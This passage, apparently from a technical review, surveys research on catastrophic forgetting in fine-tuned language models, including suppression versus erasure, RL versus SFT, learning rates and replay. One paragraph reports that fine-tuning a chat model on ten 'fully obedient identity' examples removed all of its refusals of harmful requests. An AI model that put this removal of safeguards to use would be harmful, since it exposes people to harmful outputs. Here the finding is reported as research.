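The vector r_N contains the model's errors on the new task before training. K_NN contains the similarities among the new examples, and K_ON the similarities between old and new examples. If there is one old example and one new one, with a similarity of 0.3 between them, and the new example's similarity to itself is 1, then training that raises the output on the new example by 2 also raises the output on the old one by 0.6. A developer can compute all of this before training starts.

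Hidekel and Raviv's predictions matched the actual changes almost perfectly in this setting. In separate tests on small image classifiers, one to six patterns of change accounted for 50% to 90% of the forgetting. Their proof assumes a squared-error loss, so training can end once the outputs match their targets. Language models use a different loss, under which the gap in the four-token example never stops growing, and Hidekel and Raviv leave that case open. Their formula is also only a local approximation when training changes the features.

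### How far first-order estimates reach

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how long such local estimates stay useful in models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. In some runs they first taught the model invented facts, and in others they used true facts it already knew. They then fine-tuned it on different facts for 40 or 80 steps, using LoRA and plain gradient descent. For each of 64 protected facts they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest competing answer. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero.

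Su and Zhang shifted the weights slightly in a few chosen directions and recorded how each margin responded. From these measurements they could predict the effects of other small shifts, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 at the lowest learning rate. Yet five preregistered predictions about forgetting over whole runs failed on new data. In the 0.6-billion-weight model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times the largest one at which they had checked the estimates. Random variation between training batches alone moved the weights about ten times that far in 40 steps.

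Su and Zhang had more success with the narrower question of how to put an upper limit on the chance of forgetting a particular fact. Let a be the smallest distance between the fact's margin and a threshold just above zero during one trial run. Let R be a limit on how far the margin could shift because the model's responses change during training. They tested 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. In 44,976 pairings of a fact with a run, the models never forgot a fact with R < a. A simpler limit that ignored R failed in 14 of the 112 combinations, always on facts with R ≥ a. But only 31% of the eligible facts had R < a, and the models retained most of the others too, so a large R only weakly predicts forgetting.

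A long chess run is much harder to predict. When Su and Zhang used Adam, the responses stopped scaling with the size of the shift after about ten steps, and over-training can last for thousands of steps. Gradient overlap and curvature help to explain why English gets worse and why some starting models are more fragile than others, but developers can't yet use them to predict how much English a model will retain.

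### Output embeddings of rarely seen tokens

If absent tokens get a push at every step, the damage should show up in their output embeddings. The loss gradient for the output embedding w_i is (p_i − q_i)h, so plain gradient descent moves an absent token's embedding by −ηp_i h at every position. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) gives early evidence that this push harms rare tokens. In an experiment that switched off parts of the gradient for rare tokens, perplexity on those tokens was almost ten times higher with the push from common-token contexts than without it.

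In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for the same effect in how pretrained models forget. In their main test, they continued training general models on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay and measured the rise in loss on English and code. They then repeated the training many times, each time freezing one group of weights at its pretrained values. They grouped the weights by location and by the typical size of their gradients.

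Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of the six models, and these models learned Korean at least as well as before. Freezing weights with equally small gradients in the body of the network changed forgetting by less than 3%, as did freezing them in the input embeddings, which represent tokens as the model reads them. This contrast fits the theory, because an input embedding gets no gradient from the loss unless its token appears in the text. The sixth and smallest model broke down at its usual learning rate but showed a similar pattern at a lower one.

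Changes to the body weights also contribute to catastrophic forgetting, so the subtitle of *A Deafening Silence* goes too far in placing it in these output embeddings. In the same five models, freezing the body weights with the largest gradients tested removed about 25% to 57% of the forgetting, but in four of them it also reduced the learning of Korean by 13.5% to 40.7%. The percentages for different groups of weights cannot be added together, because freezing one group affects how the others change. Output embeddings of rarely seen tokens stand out mainly because a developer can stop them from changing without losing much new learning.

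Han and colleagues also found a way to do this by changing one setting in Adam. Its step for each weight is

−η m / (√v + ε),

where m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square. The constant ε prevents division by zero and is usually 10⁻⁸. For the median output-embedding weight, √v was between about 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸. At the usual setting, even such tiny gradients lead to large steps. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. A weight with √v = 5 × 10⁻⁸ then makes about 1/2,000 of its former step, while a weight with √v = 10⁻⁴ still makes half.

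This change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of eight models, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion weights. The remaining model was the small one that broke down at its usual learning rate. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the loss on the old text rose by 0.20 instead of 0.63. The amount of Korean learned stayed within the normal variation between runs. Results for Pythia-410M were erratic, with reductions ranging from 4.6% to 46.6% over six repeats, and the runs with the smallest reductions also learned less Korean. Freezing the output embeddings of every token that appeared fewer than 1,000 times worked about as well in most models. This supports the explanation, because freezing stops the same movement by a different method.

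The amount of forgetting depended on which tokens the new data left out. Han and colleagues calculated the share of positions in the old text whose correct token appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. The loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively, although a higher learning rate explains part of the increase for Korean. The order was the same in two other models, but the measure predicted forgetting poorly across different models.

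Han and colleagues did not test chess. Bare game records contain so few distinct tokens that the share for ordinary English would probably be close to 100%. The share would be much lower for ChessGPT's training data, which included a lot of prose. This may help explain why ChessGPT showed no dramatic loss of English. Training on English explanations of chess may also cause forgetting in different weights. When the new data were English instructions, freezing all the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting in two Pythia models, while freezing the feed-forward layers in the body removed 28% and 40%.

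LoRA usually leaves the output embeddings frozen, which seems to account for much of its protection against forgetting. When Han and colleagues let a LoRA adapter change these embeddings in Qwen2.5-0.5B, loss on old text rose by 2.82, compared with 0.12 when the embeddings were frozen. Raising ε for the embeddings removed 91% of that forgetting. The adapter's learning rate was ten times that of ordinary fine-tuning, so changing the embeddings might do less damage at a lower rate.

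Repairing the embeddings after training was much less successful. In three models, 66% to 81% of the squared movement of the absent tokens' embeddings was along a single shared direction. Subtracting this shared movement recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting, even with the best choice of how much to subtract. Subtracting all of it reduced the learning of Korean by 7.7% to 133.6%, so one model ended up worse at Korean than before training.

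Han and colleagues suggest that other changes in the same embeddings had partly compensated for the shared movement during training, so subtracting only the shared movement leaves those changes correcting for a shift that is no longer there. When they removed the other changes instead, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

The failed repair doesn't show that training had erased the models' English. In a related run with 1% replay, moving all of Qwen's weights halfway back to their pretrained values reversed 81% of the forgetting but undid 30% of the new learning. But this also restores information from the original model, so it can't show how much the fine-tuned model still contained.

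## Laboratory tests of whether a lost ability is suppressed or erased

Moving a fine-tuned model's weights back towards their old values can restore an ability by putting lost information back. A researcher needs a test that supplies none of the missing ability to find out what the fine-tuned model still contains. The simplest such test is to reword the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

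### Fine-tuning as a change in what the model expects

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan suggested that a fine-tuned model often fails at an old task because it treats the prompt as an example of the new one. On their account, a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt belongs to and responds accordingly. Fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task but leaves much of the model's ability to do the old tasks intact.

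Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

p(task | prompt) = p(prompt | task) × p(task) / p(prompt).

The prior, p(task), is the probability of the task before the model processes the prompt, and p(prompt | task) is how likely the prompt would be if it came from that task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had already used the rule to explain how a model picks up a task from examples. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the examples make one task far more probable than the rest. The paper's proofs concern pretrained models and don't cover fine-tuning. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can approximate this Bayesian calculation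 if its internal activity has certain properties. It doesn't prove whether training produces those properties.

If the only tasks are chess and English, the rule gives the odds

p(chess | prompt) / p(English | prompt) = [p(prompt | chess) / p(prompt | English)] × [p(chess) / p(English)].

A chess model could fail to continue short English prompts in English even if its English was intact. Suppose chess training has raised the prior odds to 999 to 1 in favour of chess, and each word of "The dog slept by the" is ten times as likely in English as in a game record. The odds are about even after three words and about 100 to 1 in favour of English after five. If the prior odds were a million to one, they would still favour chess by 10 to 1 after five words, and the model would probably continue with a move. After three more such words, the odds would favour English by 100 to 1.

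Over-training would make such rejections more common, but only slowly. In the four-token example, the odds in favour of chess grew roughly in proportion to training time. At that rate, a model with ten times as much chess training would need just one more English word to reach the same odds.

The account also suggests that a lost ability can be recovered by making the prompt look unlike the new task, which lowers p(prompt | new task). Kotha and colleagues did this by translating requests into another language, and some of the lost abilities came back. This is strong evidence of suppression, because only the prompt had changed. A failed attempt would prove little, since some other wording might have worked. Anyone who can send text to a large deployed model can run this kind of test. But it can't show whether a chess model has kept its English, because a good answer in French would only show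 that the model had kept its French and the knowledge behind the answer.

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that fits the account. They fine-tuned three general models to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English. A fine-tuned model answered "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6% of non-food requests as unrelated to food before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards. When a meal description was in another language, the three models answered in that language 1.9% of the time on average, down from 77.3% before fine-tuning.

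This closely resembles the chess anecdote, but it doesn't establish that a change of prior was the cause, because a model that could no longer tell food from anything else would give the same replies. Tang, Hua and colleagues restored the right behaviour by passing the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which wrote the final reply. With this setup, the average recognition rate for non-food requests was 98.0%. But the original model had never lost the ability, so this result doesn't show what the fine-tuned models had kept.

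### Recovering old answers without teaching them

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a short period of retraining instead of a new prompt. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 of these people, then on questions and answers about half of that group, and finally on questions about 20,000 people who were new to the model.

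Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained saved copies of the model for a single pass on half of the old questions, then tested them on the other half. The test questions concerned different people, so the retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not supply the answers. Retrained accuracy was still nearly 100% for the copy from step 150 and 96% for the copy from the end of the stage, at step 62,500, so almost all the facts were still in the weights.

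Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, arguing that the model kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question. Their weight measurements support this. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space of directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that they were undoing it. Later steps changed the weights in a very different space, especially in the layers closest to the input. Freezing the seven lowest layers and the input embeddings raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while replaying 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%.

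They also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a released model with 7 billion weights. Training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten other harmful requests, paired with the original model's refusals, brought the rate back to about 99%. So a small amount of training can easily switch a behaviour off and on in a released model. The recovery is weaker evidence that the original ability had survived, because a model that had newly learned to refuse everything would also score well on harmful requests.

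The experiment with invented people is much cleaner, because Zheng and colleagues controlled every fact the model learned. Nobody has a complete list of what a large deployed model knew before fine-tuning, so it is harder to rule out that retraining teaches it the answers. The old and new questions were in the same language and format, so the experiment is informative about access to facts but doesn't test the loss of a whole language.

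### A shift that hides many facts at once

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which forgetting partly reversed. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group had its own set of possible answers for each attribute, so someone in group A might come from Boston but nobody in group B could. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's sets. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The new training replayed none of the old data, so the recovery must have come from information still in the model.

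Their explanation starts from the similarity between questions. All questions about hometowns have much the same form, so they produce partly similar internal activity. If α measures this overlap, then to a first approximation training moves the internal representation h of every old fact at the rate

dh/dt = −α × δ,

where δ is the average error gradient over the new facts. Early in training these errors have a lot in common, because every new answer belongs to the same set. All the old facts therefore move together, towards that set.

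For example, suppose the model's score for Boston is 3 points above its score for the best city in the other set. A shift that adds 5 points to every city in the other set leaves Boston 2 points behind, so the model answers wrongly. But Boston still leads the cities in its own set, so removing the shift would restore the right answer.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales internal activity to a fixed length. When the shared shift in activity is large, less of that length is left for the part that distinguishes one person from another. Learning each new fact separately requires that part, so training eventually shrinks the shift. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline at the end.

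To test this, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in scores over group A's facts about each attribute and subtracted that average from the scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. An average over a whole group can't contain the answer for any one person, so this is good evidence that suppression caused the collapse.

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open general model with about a billion weights, and tracked its recall of facts that it had previously answered correctly. When the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then declined, as before. With four times as many new people, the collapse was deeper and lasted longer. When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product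 partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift continues to help with the new facts and training does not undo it.

Even with real products, much of the loss was suppression. Palit and colleagues subtracted the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix in the body of the network. This restored most of the lost facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit moves the weights partly back to their old values and lowers recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new ones, so the edit did more than reverse training. Han and colleagues' similar subtraction in the output embeddings recovered almost nothing, which suggests that whether such a repair works depends heavily on where the damage is.

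OLMo is closer to a deployed model than the small transformer is, but it is only one model, and the two sets of new facts differ in other ways. These results concern isolated facts, whereas using English requires a large system of rules.

### Two timescales in an artificial grammar

Luo and colleagues studied rules directly, using an artificial grammar. It starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair. After four rounds, the sequence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol at each level has six possible pairs, which are interchangeable, roughly like "the dog slept" and "the dog was asleep". No pair belongs to two symbols, so one can work out exactly which rules produced a sequence. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences. The model was pretrained on only 128 million of them, so it had to learn the rules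 to do well on new ones.

After pretraining a transformer with 12.6 million weights for a million steps, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. Fine-tuning lasted up to ten million steps, ten times as long as pretraining, so it covers the over-trained stage well.

Luo and colleagues sampled 8,192 sequences from each saved copy of the model and counted how often the deleted rules appeared. These made up half of the total at first and soon fell to almost none. Rules at the lowest level, which produce the tokens themselves, disappeared first. With k rules kept per symbol, the time to suppress rules at level ℓ grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), so with three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. The researchers think this is because lower-level rules affect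 the next token more strongly, which gives a stronger training signal. Their derivation holds only for the lowest level, and they don't yet know why the formula also works at higher levels.

To measure what the model represented, they swapped a kept pair in the input for an equivalent deleted one and calculated how similar the model's internal activity was:

q = (1/d) × average of h(x) · h(x′),

where x and x′ are the two inputs and h is a list of d standardised activity values. A value near 1 means that the model treats the two pairs as equivalent. The value stayed near 1 long after the deleted rules had vanished from the output, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model could also use deleted rules in the input to predict what came next. It could still read the rules it no longer wrote.

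Luo and colleagues also tried a version of the prompting test, giving the model the first half of a sequence from the original grammar, including deleted rules, and letting it write the rest. Nearly all the rules within the half it wrote were kept ones. This is hard to explain as a change of prior between the old grammar and the restricted one. A deleted rule can come only from the old grammar, so a model that inferred the grammar by Bayes' rule would identify the old one and use deleted rules about half the time. However, pretraining had never presented the two grammars as separate tasks, so the model had no reason to learn to tell them apart. Prompting may work better with a general model, which has seen English prose and chess records as clearly different kinds of text.

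The relearning test is hard to interpret because slow relearning can mean deep suppression as well as erasure. Luo and colleagues retrained saved copies of their models on the full grammar. Copies saved soon after suppression relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a network with random weights could learn them. By the end of fine-tuning, only the top level still had this advantage. But relearning had already started to slow while the internal representations were intact, because longer training had made the deleted rules less and less probable, and reversing this took more steps.

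### Why erasure takes so much longer

Luo and colleagues attribute suppression to the average gradient and erasure to noise in the gradient. The average gradient steadily lowers the probability of deleted rules, as it does for any absent token, but has no consistent effect on the internal features that represent those rules. The noise arises because each batch is a random sample of sequences, and it slowly moves the weights away from the values that supported the features.

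With Adam, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If every step goes the same way, then after t steps the weight has moved a distance ηt. If the directions are random, many steps cancel out and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

t = D/η for a steady push, and t = (D/η)² for random steps.

If D = 1, a steady push takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and random steps take 10,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, a steady push takes 1,000 steps and random steps take 1,000,000. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten therefore makes suppression ten times slower but erasure a hundred times slower.

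The measurements matched this pattern. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. The curves for generation coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate, while those for internal representations coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the distance from the original weights also grew with the square root of the number of steps.

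In another experiment, Luo and colleagues separated the two causes more directly by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already more than 8 points below the highest. Training then no longer kept pushing down tokens that the model had already suppressed. Use of the deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the internal representations decayed exactly as before. So the push on absent tokens explains why the deleted rules disappear from the output, while the later loss of the internal representations comes mainly from noise.

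If noise in the weights causes erasure, then limiting the movement of the weights should prevent it. Luo and colleagues tested this by pulling the weights towards their pretrained values θ₀ at each step:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ),

where λ sets the strength of the pull. A strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run, although suppression happened as quickly as before. Weight decay, which many developers use by default, is the same operation with a target of zero:

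θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ.

Weight decay moves the weights away from their pretrained values over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this was shorter than the time noise would have taken to erase the representations, the model lost them earlier.

These scaling laws may also help explain why so little was lost in the experiment on invented people. Zheng and colleagues started fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the usual rate in the grammar experiments. If the inverse-square law applied there, erasure would take 400 times as many steps as at the higher rate.

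### From an artificial grammar to French and English

To test whether natural language behaves in the same way, Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with about 34 million weights on 3.28 billion tokens of mixed English and French text. They made this text by translating documents and randomly choosing the English or French version of each sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on English alone for 100,000 steps.

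Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped generating French. To test its internal representation of French, the researchers compared its activity for real French sentences and for the same sentences with all but the first and last words shuffled. Similar activity would mean that the model no longer distinguished a sensible French sentence from a jumble. The similarity rose sharply only after about step 100. From then on, French context also became less useful to the model for predicting the next English sentence. The results were similar for English and Turkish, which have much less in common than English and French, and for training without weight decay.

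Relearning slowed at about the same time. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately when training on mixed text resumed. Copies from step 1,000 onwards took much longer, almost as long as a model that had only ever trained on English. This slower recovery agrees with the internal measure, and together they make a strong case that the later copies' French was erased rather than suppressed.

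The gap between suppression and erasure was much narrower than in the grammar. One hundred steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, only 0.1% of the pretraining text, so a language can be erased without an extremely long run, at least in a model this small. Luo and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights on code that left out certain formatting styles, and found a similar separation only in some cases. Their experiments show that suppression and erasure can happen at very different speeds, but not how many steps either would take in a deployed model with hundreds of billions of weights. The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, and RL might behave differently.

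### What this implies for a chess model

If the same dynamics apply to chess, moderate fine-tuning on bare moves should suppress a general model's English, and very long training should begin to erase it. This is an inference from other kinds of data, and no published study has tested it on chess. The danger of over-training would be that the erasure is hard to notice. Noise would keep moving the weights away from values that support English, even though the loss on games was flat and the model already answered everything with moves.

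The learning rate would matter as much as the number of games. Under the inverse-square law, doubling the rate would cause erasure after a quarter as many games. Many developers lower the learning rate during a run, which would delay erasure. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the random drift by the end should match that of a run one third as long at the full rate.

The law may not apply so neatly to chess training. The restricted grammar used the same symbols as the full one, while bare chess moves have little in common with English prose. The average chess gradient might therefore damage English features directly where it opposes the English gradient, erasing them sooner than noise alone would. Palit and colleagues' results suggest a different complication. Common openings and notation conventions help to predict moves in almost every game, so a shared shift towards chess would remain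 useful. As with the real products, training might never remove that shift, and English could stay hidden for as long as chess training continued.

The experiment proposed earlier, which saves copies of a chess-trained model at many points in training, could test whether English is suppressed or erased with a few additions. At each point, the researcher could try longer English prompts, briefly retrain a copy on a small sample of English, and compare the model's internal activity on real and shuffled sentences. If relearning becomes slow at the same point that this activity stops differing between the two, the ability has probably been erased. The saved copies would also provide a record of the whole training run, which is missing from recovery tests on released specialists such as the theorem-proving model Goedel-Prover-V2.

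## Comparisons of training methods: what makes the loss of ability larger or smaller

The experiments on grammar and French used only supervised fine-tuning, so other methods might suppress or erase abilities at different speeds. Researchers have since compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and varied the learning rate, the data mix and the starting model. Some of these choices change forgetting roughly tenfold with little effect on performance on the new task.

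### Learning from the model's own outputs

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings, so that one bad setting could not make a method look worse than it was. They compared the best trade-offs that RL and SFT achieved between the new task and six general benchmarks. As performance on the new task improved, the general scores barely changed with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss of general ability.

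The RL runs had no KL penalty, so something else kept the models close to where they started. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training examples. Suppose a chess position has two good moves, A and B, and a model gives A a probability of 0.4, B a probability of 0.1 and the bad moves a total of 0.5. RL samples moves from the model and rewards A and B equally. If training removes the bad moves and keeps the ratio between the good ones, the model ends with 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. An SFT dataset might always give B as the answer, which would move all the probability to B. Both models always choose a good move, but the KL divergence D(new‖old) is log 2 = 0.69 for the RL model and log 10 = 2.30 for the SFT model.

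Discarding the wrong answers in this way gives the distribution closest to the original among those that always earn the reward. Its divergence from the original is −log P, where P is the original model's probability of a correct answer. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a common form of RL converges to the closest solution the model can represent.

The gradient formula behind the four-token example suggests another reason why training on a model's own outputs does less damage. In text the model has just generated, each token appears about as often as the model predicts, so the upward and downward pushes on the token's score cancel on average. Only the reward creates a consistent push, and this fades once nearly all answers are right. The push from a fixed dataset continues, so over-training by RL should do less harm than over-training by SFT, although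 random variation between samples could still move the weights during RL.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between the methods in models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The answers used for SFT came from a larger model. The drop is an average over tasks outside the training data, and a negative drop is a slight improvement.

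| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Both teams also tried simpler forms of RL, which still caused little forgetting. In the version that Shenfeld and colleagues used, the model learned only from its correct answers, so the protection against forgetting can't come from learning from mistakes.

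One of Chen and colleagues' results doesn't fit the theory well. SFT on correct answers sampled from the original model still caused much more forgetting than RL, even though those answers should be the closest possible target. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. The likely reason is that a fixed sample no longer matches what the model would produce once the model changes, so further training moves it towards those particular answers.

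### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. They took a small image network that had learned to recognise clothing and measured how much of this ability it lost during further training on digits. In the digit task, the network could give any odd digit as the answer for an odd one, and any even digit for an even one. The best predictor of forgetting was D(old‖new), the divergence of the trained model from the original, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

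They then tested the idea by varying the SFT data. For the digit task, they could calculate which correct labels would change the network's outputs least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. These results are strong evidence that, in this setting, what the network learns to output matters more than the algorithm. If the rule held for chess models, a developer could estimate the loss of English using only chess prompts. But Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger change on the new task should damage other abilities, and Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

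Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions and then studied its attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. To find the heads that affected its answers, they replaced a head's activity with its activity on an altered question, such as one about a different molecule, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The selected heads make up a circuit.

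The original model's circuit contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. In the runs that learned the new task best, the RL model's circuit kept 72.5% of these heads and the SFT model's kept 59.0%. SFT learned the chemistry task faster, but the RL model retained more of its earlier abilities. It did so even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's, so divergence alone did not predict forgetting in this experiment.

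Two features of the experiment weaken this result as evidence against the KL rule. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, but the rule concerns divergence on the new task. They also started the RL run from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, not with RL alone.

The circuit measure also has problems. It identifies heads used for chemistry questions, which may not be the ones that support other abilities. It also counts overlap that would occur by chance. In another comparison, the SFT model's circuit contained 46.0% of all heads and 52% of the original circuit, while a random selection of the same size would contain about 46% of the original circuit. The RL model's circuit contained 68% of the original circuit, against about 51% expected by chance. RL still preserved more, but the raw percentages make both circuits look better preserved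 than they were.

### Learning rate

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to reduce forgetting, but it often reduces learning too. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ for SFT on the model's own answers, the model forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, vary the rate during training instead. They start from two facts about a single step. The change in the log-probability of any old text is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The size of the gradient, in turn, is at most proportional to the square root of the current loss. Together these give an upper limit on the rise in old-task loss:

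ΔL_old ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A batch with a high loss can therefore do more damage. To keep the main term constant, they set

η = κ / √L,

where κ is a constant that the developer chooses. The rate at a loss of 4 is then half the rate at a loss of 1. Their method, FINCH, uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

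FINCH was tested on two models and three tasks: chemistry questions, instructions in Galician, and facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows the results for the invented authors. Each change is an average over four general benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new-task accuracy | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: new-task accuracy | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
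| Original model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| SFT, pulled towards original weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Across all six combinations of model and task, the total net loss was 61.9 points for SFT and 3.9 for FINCH, a reduction of about 93%. In these averages, gains on one benchmark can hide losses on another. With FINCH, Llama-3-8B still lost 4.2 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation for a passage.

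FINCH would probably be less useful for an over-trained chess model. It limits the damage at each step, so the total permitted damage grows with the number of steps. The loss on chess games also never approaches zero, because players choose different moves in the same position. FINCH raises the learning rate as the loss falls, so most of a long run would use the higher rate. In the grammar experiments, a higher rate made noise erase internal features much sooner.

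### Replay

Replay deals more directly with the lack of general text in fine-tuning, because it mixes some pretraining data back in. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay a model needs. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each. Replay made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning data. Across 1,500 runs, they found that 1% was usually enough to prevent most forgetting, with almost no loss of performance on the new task.

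Their formula for the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning is

L_after = L_before + A × D^β / [(1 + Bp)N]^α + E,

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the replayed share. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. In this formula, replay has the same effect as making the model larger. For DM Mathematics, a set of mathematics problems very different from web text, B is 9,135. With 1% replay, the model forgets as if it had about 92 times as many weights.

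For a model with 109 million weights, fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of DM Mathematics, the published constants imply that 1% replay cuts the rise in pretraining loss from about 0.9 to 0.1. For the same model fine-tuned on the same number of tokens from arXiv papers, the rise falls from about 0.36 to 0.14. Replaying 1% helps most with text that is far from the pretraining data, which also causes the most forgetting without replay. Bare chess moves are probably this kind of text.

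The formula may not hold for a long chess run, because Bethune and colleagues measured each model where its loss on unseen fine-tuning text was lowest, before any over-training, and a chess developer can use billions of tokens instead of 30 million. Some protection should still last. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) argues that replay moves the point where training settles to one where the model keeps its old knowledge, much as in the four-token example.

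Replay can't always prevent forgetting completely. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a lower limit on forgetting that depends on the model's capacity, although replay allowed fast fine-tuning at a high learning rate with little forgetting. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) treats the share of replay data required for larger models as an open question.

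*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that introducing some of the target data early reduces forgetting, as replay does. In the same experiments, models could train on the target data up to 64 times before overfitting, so a developer may get no warning from the loss on unseen examples during a long narrow run. Replay can also improve performance on the new task. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Kotha and Liang found that replay made target data up to 2.06 times as efficient, though it did not replace the benefit of seeing the domain early. A base model that saw many chess games during pretraining might therefore lose less English when a developer later specialises it in chess.

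### LoRA

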